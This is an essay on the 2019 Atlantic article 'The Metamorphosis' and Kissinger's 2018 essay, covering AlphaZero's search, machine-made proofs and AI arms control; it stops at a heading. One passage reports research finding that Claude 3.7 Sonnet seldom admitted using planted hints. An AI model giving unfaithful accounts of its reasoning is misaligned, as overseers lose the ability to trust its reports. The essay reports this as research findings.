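# "The Metamorphosis" (2019): Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher on how AI will change human thought

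## The article and the 2018 essay behind it

*The Metamorphosis* is an article on artificial intelligence (AI) by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, published in the August 2019 issue of the American magazine The Atlantic. They argue that people are handing judgment over to machines that cannot give reasons for what they do, and that this will change what counts as knowledge, how states plan for war and how people understand themselves. Much of this came from an earlier essay in the same magazine, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in which Kissinger (2018), writing alone and in darker terms, warned that human society was unprepared for AI.

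Both texts rely on a few basic ideas. Machine learning is a way of building software in which the program derives its behaviour from data or experience instead of rules written by hand. In self-play, a game program gets that experience by playing against itself, and it uses the results to adjust how it chooses later moves. Such systems are often opaque, meaning that people can check an output, such as whether a move won or a diagnosis was right, but cannot follow the reasons for it, because training produces a mass of numbers rather than a chain of argument. The Enlightenment was the eighteenth-century movement that replaced religious authority with reason, open to everyone, as the basis of knowledge.

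### The authors and their meetings

Kissinger, who was 96 when the article appeared, had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. He claimed no technical knowledge, and in an April 2019 interview, The Catalyst's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* (2019), he called himself a newcomer to the field. Schmidt had run Google for a decade and chaired its parent company, Alphabet, until the start of 2018. He was to leave Alphabet's board in June 2019 but continue advising the company on technical matters, according to Inquirer Technology's *Eric Schmidt leaves Google board, ending an era* (2019). He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a fifteen-member body that Congress had created through a defence law. NSCAI (2019) described the commission's work in a July update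 to Congress. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist known for his work on computer vision, was moving from Cornell Tech, a graduate school in New York, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also sat on Amazon's board, according to MIT News' *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*.

The Atlantic's author note lists the three men's main positions, past and present, but leaves out the commission, the advisory work for Alphabet and the Amazon board seat. The omissions matter because the article calls the AI revolution "unstoppable", and two of the three then had ties to companies driving it.

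*What Is Real?* (Computer History Museum, 2021) recounts that Schmidt and Kissinger met in 2008, when Kissinger visited Google and voiced a worry that the company was a threat to civilization. Kissinger later explained in a TIME interview, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, that he did not want one organization to have a monopoly on supplying information. His interest in AI began with a talk he tried to avoid. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December 2021, he recalled that Schmidt stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in and listen. TIME places the talk at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private transatlantic conference. The 2018 essay dates it to "three years ago", some months before the program AlphaGo defeated the world's best Go players. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so 2015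 is the likelier date.

After the talk, Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people, which met every three or four weeks. The authors write in the article that they had been meeting for three years, but Kissinger recalled in TIME that Huttenlocher joined at the end of the seminar period, because of his technical competence, to help the other two write down what they had discussed. The three years therefore probably include the wider seminars, and all three wrote together for a shorter time.

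### "How the Enlightenment Ends"

Kissinger opens the 2018 essay with the talk. The speaker described a computer program that would soon challenge champions at Go, a board game more complex than chess, and insisted that the program had trained itself through practice and that nobody could have programmed its skill in advance. (AlphaGo learned from records of human games as well as from self-play.) As a historian, Kissinger wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

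Kissinger answers with a history of knowledge. In his account, the fifteenth-century printing press let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. The internet then began to displace reason with data. Its users retrieve information and seldom ask what it means, while search engines learn to predict each user's preferences. "Individuals turn into data, and data become regnant," he writes. AI would complete the shift from reason to data. Later in the essay he gives a longer list of the ways societies have explained the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. He fears that nothing will follow ideology, and that people will live among results they cannot interpret in a way that is meaningful to them.

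Kissinger gives three specific reasons for this fear. One is that AI may produce results nobody intended because it lacks the context to understand an instruction. His example is Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl, which became racist and sexist. He concedes that some in the technology world blamed a badly run experiment, but asks whether small deviations like this might build up into catastrophic ones.

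Kissinger also worries that AI may achieve its makers' goals but change human thought and values in the process. People had played Go both to win and to learn strategies they might apply elsewhere in life. AI "knows only one purpose: to win", and its victories have changed the game's purpose. Kissinger likewise worries that children may come to learn their values through conversations with algorithms.

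The remaining concern is that AI may reach its goals without being able to explain why its choices were the best ones, or that the reasons may be impossible to express in human language. Kissinger thinks "artificial intelligence" may be the wrong name for what he calls unprecedented memorization and computation. People who mistake this for thought, and either imitate it or simply accept its results, risk losing their own ability to think.

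He ends by saying that developers should ask themselves his questions and build answers into their engineering, and that the U.S. government should consider appointing a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to help the country work out what it wants from AI.

Experts disagreed about the essay. For Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018), a reporter asked half a dozen people about it. Daniel Weld, who studies human-computer interaction, worried that human abilities might atrophy, while Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, said that AI at that stage was a tool like a calculator. A blogger's reply in Scientific American, *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, treated the essay as one more misinformed pronouncement by a famous person.

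### The argument of the article

"The Metamorphosis" starts by contrasting AI with traditional programs, which could only support human reasoning. AI draws conclusions from data, learns from its own experience and then acts, so a growing share of judgment passes from people to machines. The article calls this transfer the revolutionary aspect of AI. Its leading example is the chess program AlphaZero. An everyday example is that some driverless cars waiting at a red light occasionally inch forward, as impatient human drivers do, although nothing in the driving rules they were given suggests it. The article asks how the cars learned this, if they did, and for what purpose.

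According to "The Metamorphosis," AI systems "today, and perhaps inherently," struggle to explain how they reach their solutions or why those solutions are better, so people must interpret them. The article compares AI to the oracle of Delphi, whose cryptic messages the ancient Greeks had to interpret for themselves. The comparison fits in that people do the interpreting in both cases, but it blurs two kinds of obscurity. The meaning of a Delphic answer was unclear, whereas anyone can understand a chess move by AlphaZero and check whether it wins without knowing the reason for it.

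After examples from military strategy and digital companionship, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher turn to history. They write that absorbing AI into an existing culture has no precedent, and that the nearest comparison is the passage from the medieval to the modern period. Medieval people understood the universe as a divine creation. When the Christian Church lost its unity, Europe needed another unifying idea, and Enlightenment philosophers supplied one in reason and experiment. The scale of the comparison drew ridicule almost at once. *Save The Artificial Intelligence Party For When It Actually Becomes Intelligent* (2019), an opinion piece published in The Federalist on 26 July, likened the article's conclusions to an encyclopedia entry on hyperbole.

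Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher base their philosophical comparison on Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher of the late Enlightenment. In their summary, Kant traced truth to the effect of the human mind's structure on observed reality. He argued that people never perceive the world as it is in itself, because the mind orders whatever the senses deliver in space and time and under concepts such as cause and effect. Because all human minds share this structure, people can agree on what they find. AI's truth, they write, is "more contingent and ambiguous", since it modifies itself as it acquires and analyses data.

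They give the point only two sentences, which is too few. Human beliefs also change with the data, and Kant never denied it; he was describing the fixed frame within which people revise their beliefs. Many AI systems, meanwhile, stop learning once their training is over. On Kant's terms, AI would be different because a trained system sorts its data by a structure that human minds do not share. The Kantian argument then rests on opacity, and it is only as strong as the claim that people cannot learn to read that structure.

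### What changed between 2018 and 2019

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher present "The Metamorphosis" as a continuation of Kissinger's 2018 essay, which they cite as having already described the transfer of judgment. But they reverse one of the essay's central claims without comment. In 2018 Kissinger distinguished AI from automation by saying that automation deals with means, while AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives." In 2019 the three authors write that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals", that it does not reflect on itself, and that it is wrong to ascribe human qualities to it.

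The later statement fits the evidence in both texts better. Kissinger's own examples from 2018 contradict his claim about ends, because a Go program's makers give it its only goal, winning, and the program finds the way to win. Neither text explains the change, but an obvious possible reason is that two co-authors with technical backgrounds had joined Kissinger.

After this correction, the main danger in the article is that people will stop asking questions because AI's answers are so good, rather than that a machine will pursue objectives of its own. AI without its own goals can still do harm, but "The Metamorphosis" reduces the concern about unintended results, which came first in 2018, to a brief proposal to audit AI and correct it when it gets human values wrong, and no longer mentions Tay or the Incas. Its argument is mainly about the other two concerns from 2018, which were changes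 in human thought and AI's inability to explain its conclusions.

Kissinger's 2018 essay attributed the end of the Age of Religion to the printing press, which made the parallel with AI direct, since in both cases a new machine changes how people know things. "The Metamorphosis" attributes it to the break-up of the Church and doesn't mention printing. This weakens the precedent, because the medieval case no longer shows a technology doing what "The Metamorphosis" predicts for AI. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher may have meant the comparison only to show the scale of the change. Kissinger himself kept a version of the earlier argument. In April 2019 he told The Catalyst that philosophers and religious leaders had until then put forward concepts for science to implement, and that AI could reverse this order.

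Both texts are full of questions. Kissinger used his to build up to the warning in his last sentence, that without an early start "we shall discover that we started too late". In the 2019 article, the three authors say their whole purpose is to frame a more detailed set of questions, because none of them can analyse the subject from within his own field. They see hopeful trends in health, safety and longevity, and admit that they differ in how optimistic they are. They never say who is more optimistic, or about what, so a reader cannot tell which of the article's worries all three share. They also drop Kissinger's call for a presidential commission and instead invite people in other disciplines to join the inquiry.

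### Yuk Hui's objection

The philosopher of technology Yuk Hui replied to the 2018 essay in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), published in the January issue of e-flux journal. He asks why the growing power of machines should mean the end of the Enlightenment. In his view, Enlightenment thought spread through modern technology, which carried a single European standard of rationality and progress to the rest of the world, and AI continues that process. Kissinger had described a dominating technology "in search of a guiding philosophy", but Hui argues that technology has become its own philosophy.

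Part of this objection applies only to the title of Kissinger's essay. In the text he writes that the order the Age of Reason created is "in upheaval", but never that the Enlightenment is over. The rest of the objection depends on what "Enlightenment" means. If the Enlightenment was above all a universally valid method of calculation, Hui is right. The historian Darrin McMahon made a related point to Axios, saying that computers excel at the "instrumental reason", a weighing of profit and loss, that the Enlightenment prized.

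Kissinger, however, had in mind a "liberated, analytic human reason" to which people submit inherited beliefs. By that standard, a result whose grounds nobody can examine is a real break, however much calculation went into it. Hui mostly doesn't address this concern about explanation. Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment, which neither Atlantic piece cites, supports Kissinger here. It defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Kant's examples were people who let a book, a pastor or a doctor think for them, and a machine could fill the same role.

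Hui's second charge, that Kissinger omits the political side of the Enlightenment, is harder to answer. European powers used navigational and military technology to colonize much of the world, and the universal values they brought placed the West at the centre. Kissinger comes closest to this when he credits the Age of Reason with shaping "the contemporary world order", but he does not say who imposed that order on whom. He uses the Incas to represent humanity in general, bewildered by a superior culture, and leaves out their conquest. The 2019 article does not address this either. Hui proposes developing several traditions of technology, each rooted in a local understanding of the world, and ends by taking Kissinger's essay as an invitation to that work.

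Hui also asks why an essay on the fate of reason should close by urging the United States to make AI a national priority. Kissinger said he wanted to relate AI to "humanistic traditions", and he complained that governments were more likely to study its uses for security than the "transformation of the human condition". VentureBeat (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had quoted Kissinger in a memo asking President Trump for a national AI strategy and a presidential commission. In the passage of the May 2018 memo reproduced by MeriTalk, Mattis borrowed the phrase about the human condition, but he wanted the country to lead in that transformation as well as in defence. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later that year, and Schmidt became its chairman.

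## AlphaZero and knowledge that people cannot follow

"The Metamorphosis" uses the chess program AlphaZero as its main evidence that machines reach conclusions people cannot follow. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write in The Atlantic that in less than 24 hours it became the best chess player in the world, using moves that were counterintuitive or simply wrong by the standards of both people and "human-trained machines". They list questions they call "currently unanswerable", including how AlphaZero could invent a new approach to chess so quickly and what "the reality it explored" was.

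The facts match DeepMind's own account, which David Silver and colleagues published in Science in December 2018. AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours and was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, after about four. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Stockfish was already far stronger than any grandmaster.

In its nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

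### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers change during training. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability P, which estimates how promising the move is before any search. It also gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Before training, these outputs are close to random.

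The search looks ahead from the position on the board. At each step it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much weight goes to moves with few visits. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update Q for every move along the path. The search then starts again from the current position in the game. In training, AlphaZero made 800 such passes before each move. It chose its move according to how many visits each one had received.

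Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the search has visited a position 15 times, trying move A 14 times and move B once. The network gives A a P of 0.60 and B a P of 0.15, and A's Q so far is also higher, at 0.10 against 0.05. A scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.60 × √15 / 15, or about 0.33. B scores 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.15 × √15 / 2, or about 0.49. B scores higher because it has had only one visit, so the search explores it next even though its P and Q are both lower.

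If the position it finds there is worth −0.25, B's average drops to −0.10 and its score to 0.20. A now scores 0.34, so the search goes back to A. If the position is worth 0.45 instead, B's average rises to 0.25 and its score to 0.55, and the search tries B again.

AlphaZero then retrains its network on the results. Training moves the network's move probabilities closer to the share of visits each move received in the search, and its predicted outcomes closer to how the games ended. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. If an odd-looking move keeps doing well in the search, its probability goes up in later games, regardless of what people think of it.

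Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, pointed out in July 2019 that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, explains how AlphaZero could invent a new approach, which was one of the article's questions. The computer analyst Jonathan Bartlett gave a plain answer to the question about the "reality it explored" in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI*. Chess has a vast number of possible positions, most of them unexplored, and a program that searches enough of them will find something new.

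These answers explain the method but not the individual move. Someone who understands every step of the procedure still can't say why AlphaZero plays a quiet retreat instead of an obvious capture, at least not in terms that would help in another game. Bartlett conceded that the program may have found a way of playing that is "effective but not understandable". The article would have been stronger if it had been limited to this problem.

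### Games with fixed rules

Chess may also be a poor guide to other tasks. The blogger who replied in Scientific American to Kissinger's 2018 essay accused him of a "conflation error", meaning that he took success in games as a sign of similar success elsewhere. Chess and Go are "bounded" because their rules never change, and a chess manual written a century ago is still useful. Handling insurance claims or running a supply chain is "unbounded" because regulations and markets keep changing and nobody can write down all the rules. The blogger compares this to chess with rules that depend on the city and the day of the week.

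In Mind Matters, the computer engineer Eric Holloway raised a similar objection and predicted that "peak AI" is inevitable. He argued that AI works only where the same rules lead to good decisions at every stage, because a program has to follow each line of decisions to its end. With two choices at each step, ten decisions give 1,024 endings and twenty give over a million, so doubling the computing power allows only one more step. The arithmetic is correct, but AlphaZero does not follow every line to its end. Its network evaluates unfinished positions and steers the search away from most lines. It beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million.

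Bartlett's version of the objection is more accurate. He wrote that AlphaZero works only because it can simulate the whole game within preset rules. That was true of AlphaZero, but in November 2019 DeepMind described MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at chess while planning with a model of the game that it had learned for itself.

The fixed-rules objection has failed as a forecast of what AI could do. The general-purpose models of 2026 write software, answer open-ended questions and carry out tasks on the web, where nobody can list the rules in advance. Unlike AlphaZero, they were first trained on enormous amounts of human writing. The critics were right that self-play from the rules alone would not be enough, but they were wrong to treat this as a limit on AI.

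A narrower form of the objection is harder to dismiss. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, by the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), quotes Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods. LeCun wrote in September 2026 that today's systems can invent solutions only when the problem can be expressed in discrete symbols and a computer can check the answer without help from people or experiments. He thinks this leaves mathematics, coding and whatever ordinary software can simulate accurately. A possible counterexample from biology is disputed. Anthropic said that its model Claude had made a discovery about enzymes autonomously, but Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen who had shared unpublished work on the same enzymes with the model, contested this. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

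Automatic checking also matters for the article's argument about explanation, because when a computer can tell whether an answer is right, a system can keep improving by trial and reward without anyone understanding its reasons. The Scientific American blogger did agree with Kissinger on this subject, noting that after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car could provide data about its operations but no explanation of why it had crashed.

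### What players have learned from the programs

"The Metamorphosis" leaves open whether AI systems are "perhaps inherently" unable to teach. Researchers have since tested this on AlphaZero. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside its network using probes, which are simple formulas for predicting things like king safety from the network's internal numbers. They found many such concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. "The Metamorphosis" says that AlphaZero's learning process ignored centuries of human strategy. This is true of the training's inputs, but AlphaZero rediscovered a good deal of that strategy during training.

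McGrath then joined a team that looked for ideas AlphaZero had and people lacked. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. They searched for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected, using as few of the numbers as possible. They kept a concept only if another AI program could use it to play better in relevant positions and it contained information missing from human games.

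The team turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The players first looked for the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally tried new puzzles. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the kingside, where most of the play is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

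This is good evidence against "inherently", but the result is modest. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games. The method can also miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the network. More importantly, Schut and colleagues never put the new concepts into words. They had to rely on grandmasters who were among the best players in the world to generalise from examples, so people still did the interpreting, as the article had said they would.

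In a 2023 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the quality of human moves rose markedly. Players also tried more new moves, and these were more often good ones. But a Go program judged the quality, so a player who had memorised the moves it rates highest would score well without knowing the reasons for them. The results therefore don't show how much the professionals understood.

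AlphaZero gave no verbal explanation for its moves. Current language models do give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be the real ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

### Machine proofs and human understanding

An unreliable account of how a model reached its answer does less harm in mathematics, because anyone with the training can check a written proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Gamburd therefore thinks that mathematics is where Kissinger's worry can be tested. Kissinger had left the question of explanation open in 2018, but in a 2023 Wall Street Journal article he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher answered that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". Gamburd remarks that knowledge without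 understanding has an exact meaning only in mathematics, where people can know that a theorem is true because a computer has checked the proof, while nobody can say why it is true.

He had in mind a theorem about the equations that describe how fluids such as water and air move. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a proof on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity such as its velocity becoming infinite. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The case without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the problem, is a separate question.

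The proof came as a 166-page paper and a version of about 616,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Gamburd calls the Lean version a certificate, which makes a result certain without showing anyone why it holds. A demonstration, by contrast, requires someone to have followed it. When he wrote, on 20 September, nobody had publicly claimed to have read even the paper in full. Two days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted James Maynard of Oxford, who said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

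Gamburd does not object to computers in mathematics as such. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check nearly two thousand cases in their proof that four colours suffice for any map, but the strategy was theirs and they could explain it. His best recent example is very close to the OpenAI result. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI assistance, proved that solutions of related fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. They called their first draft the worst writeup in the history of mathematics, but Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao by telephone in half an hour. People may therefore be able to understand the ideas behind a proof even when it is badly written.

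Much the same has happened with the Navier–Stokes proof. Before the end of September, Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, had rewritten its first half for human readers in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). In it they call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematics. They completed the account in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The two papers total more than 280 pages, much longer than the original.

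In their account, the proof begins with a swirling flow that collapses towards a point, so that its velocity becomes infinite at a fixed moment. This flow alone would need a force that also grows without limit, because of a shrinking ring-shaped region around the axis. The proof adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses inside the ring. The surrounding flow first amplifies each pulse, and then the fluid's viscosity damps it. Meanwhile, the pulse carries momentum across the flow, which on average cancels the part of the force that grows without limit. The pulses leave smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce. The remaining force is smooth, and the velocity still becomes infinite.

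Lei and Ren devised a simpler model to explain the core of the flow and removed some intermediate steps in which the original recalculates the pressure. Those changes would be hard to make without understanding the parts involved. Lei and Ren also acknowledge using AI tools to prepare and polish the second paper, so AI had some part in the explanation as well as in the proof.

People can follow OpenAI's proof, then. It also differs from AlphaZero's chess moves, which come with no argument, because its 166 pages were an argument from the start, though a long and badly written one. Gamburd knew this, and he expected the real break to come later, with proofs too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime. His reason is that training rewards proofs based on whether the proof checker accepts them, regardless of how clear they are. This is a serious argument about incentives, but the Navier–Stokes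 case does little to support it, since a readable account of the whole proof appeared within about two months.

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, has proposed a stricter test that he calls the AlphaZero Test. A program would have to settle a deep conjecture from its statement alone, without access to existing mathematics, as AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Sarnak expects the program to fail, because the known proofs depend on theories that people built up over generations. If it succeeded, he says, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. OpenAI's agents did not take this test, since they could draw on everything mathematicians had published. Gamburd concludes that the proof derives from human theory. It may be more original than that suggests, because Lei and Ren describe its mechanism as different from that of Alpöge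 and Buckmaster, who build up finer and finer layers of flow.

The more immediate difficulty is speed. Bryna Kra, a mathematician whom Gamburd quotes, says that machines are producing solutions faster than mathematicians can read them, "much less digest them". Lei and Ren needed weeks to explain what the agents had produced in 88 hours, and few results will get that much attention. Gamburd proposes that mathematicians accept no result until someone understands it well enough to explain to others why it is true. Mathematicians can follow this rule because waiting a few months for an explanation does little harm, but a commander who has to act on a machine's advice within minutes could not.

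## Arms control, digital companions and the proposed remedies

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher illustrate the effects of AI with two cases, one from national security and one from private life. They begin with nuclear strategy, Kissinger's own field.

### The argument about deterrence

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison define deterrence as preventing an attack by threatening harm out of all proportion to any benefit the attacker could expect. The potential attacker has to believe that its opponent has both the weapons to retaliate and the will to use them. By 1962, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

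Arms control added limits that each side could check. Missile launchers are large and easy to count, and the two governments agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Some treaties, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, also aimed to prevent "crisis instability", in which one side feels it must strike first because it believes the other is about to.

"The Metamorphosis" argues that hardly any of this will survive once AI matters to national security. Arms control requires states to disclose what they have. But if AI develops weapons and tactics in secret simulations, much of their value depends on adversaries not knowing about them. A state that disclosed them would lose that advantage, so each state has a reason to hide its capabilities. Its rivals then have to guess at them, and fear of the unknown may tempt someone to strike first. The article poses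 this last step as a question but adds that the result "could mean absolute insecurity".

"The Metamorphosis" uses "opacity" in two senses without distinguishing them. In the discussion of AlphaZero, it means that a trained AI system may be hard to predict even for its owner. In the argument about disclosure, it means ordinary secrecy, where a weapon is hidden from rivals but its owner understands it. Secrecy is enough for that argument, but unpredictability would make it stronger, because a state could hand over all its code and inspectors still might not know what the system would do in a crisis.

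### Scharre's reply

Paul Scharre, a military analyst, replied in July 2019 that software had already caused this problem. Inspectors can count aircraft, but two that look identical may have very different capabilities because of their software, and an update can change those capabilities overnight. In his view, AI makes an existing problem worse. That seems right, and it counts against the claim that almost nothing in existing strategy still applies, since governments negotiated several nuclear treaties while they were adding more software to their weapons.

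Scharre also pointed out that AI may improve intelligence gathering and so make states more transparent to one another. A program that sorts satellite images can find things human analysts would miss. This is a fair correction, but more transparency doesn't always make war less likely. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation warned in 2018 that AI might help a state track its rival's mobile missile launchers. A rival that relies on hiding its launchers to be able to retaliate has a reason to use them early if it thinks they are exposed.

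His third complaint was that "The Metamorphosis" never defines "weapons of unknowable potency". The phrase could refer to weapons the rival knows too little about, which are common, or to weapons whose effects nobody can know before using them. Even with a definition, it isn't obvious whether the uncertainty would make a first strike more or less likely. Suppose a government puts the damage from being attacked first at 100 and the damage from retaliation, if it strikes first itself, at 60. It does better to strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent. Ignorance about the rival's new weapons might raise its estimate of that chance from 50 to 70 per cent, and it would strike. But if the same ignorance also makes it expect damage of 80 from retaliation, the threshold rises to 80 per cent and it waits. "The Metamorphosis" was right to leave open whether such weapons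 would make conflict more or less likely.

Scharre acknowledged the difficulty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines the characteristics that make military AI hard to control and proposes steps that states could take now to improve the chances of later agreements.

### What Kissinger and Schmidt proposed later

Kissinger came to a similar position. With Allison, he named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear technology. AI is digital, so there is little to count, and its use is hard to observe. It also spreads too fast for negotiations that last decades. They argued that restraints would have to come before machines "begin to set their own objectives", which some experts expected within five years. Kissinger had returned to language from his 2018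 essay that the 2019 article had dropped.

All three differences make verification harder, yet Kissinger and Allison were more hopeful about talks than the 2019 article had been. Their reason comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each feared that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. A state can describe how it guards its weapons without revealing its war plans. This answers the argument about disclosure well for accidents and theft, which both sides want to prevent, but much less well for capabilities that one side hopes to use against the other.

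They proposed that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss AI privately at their next meeting, each explaining how he saw the risks and what his country was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise on further talks. Eventually, they wanted an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where they dismiss a proposal for a global governmental body because leading states would have to subordinate their sovereignty. Inspections would also require states to give up some sovereignty, and they don't say how much a great power would accept.

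Schmidt took another route in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state came close to building it alone, frightened rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on the system's training and escalating, if necessary, to missile attacks on data centres. Because every state knows this, all should be deterred from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

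In 2019 Schmidt and his co-authors feared that ignorance would lead states to strike first, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of a first strike, against computers, to keep relations stable. For the threat to work, states have to know a good deal about each other's AI projects, since a government that cannot tell an ordinary data centre from one used in a bid for dominance may attack the wrong one or do nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more transparency, including inspections in which an AI system would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits. This develops Scharre's point that AI can help states see what is happening, but it also brings back a problem raised in 2019, because both governments would have to trust a verdict from a system whose reasoning they might be unable to follow.

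MAIM also lacks the clear trigger that nuclear deterrence has. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and nothing marks the point at which a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to bomb.

### What states have agreed

Biden and Xi discussed AI in California in November 2023, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva the following May to discuss it further. When the presidents met again in Lima, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn carried a report that the official Chinese summary echoed the point.

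The sentence covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president could keep full control of the launch order while relying entirely on a machine's warning of incoming missiles. The 2019 article had mentioned false signals of this kind among the dangers that arms control existed to prevent.

Under President Donald Trump the two governments have gone further, at least in words. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The channel for AI incidents is close to what Kissinger and Allison had in mind, because neither side has to reveal its best systems to use it.

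Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

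Separate talks at the United Nations in Geneva covered drones that choose their own targets. On 21 November 2026, governments there agreed to open a path towards international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most states want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Science Diplomat reports from the same meeting that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

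None of these agreements yet requires states to allow inspections. The 2019 argument would predict this, but AI's secrecy may not be the reason. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, the month the article appeared, and Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty on long-range weapons in 2023. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, attributes the decline of such treaties to a wider geopolitical breakdown. Those treaties covered missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count. If states no longer keep even those agreements, mistrust between governments explains the lack of AI inspections at least as well as any feature of the technology.

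### Digital companions

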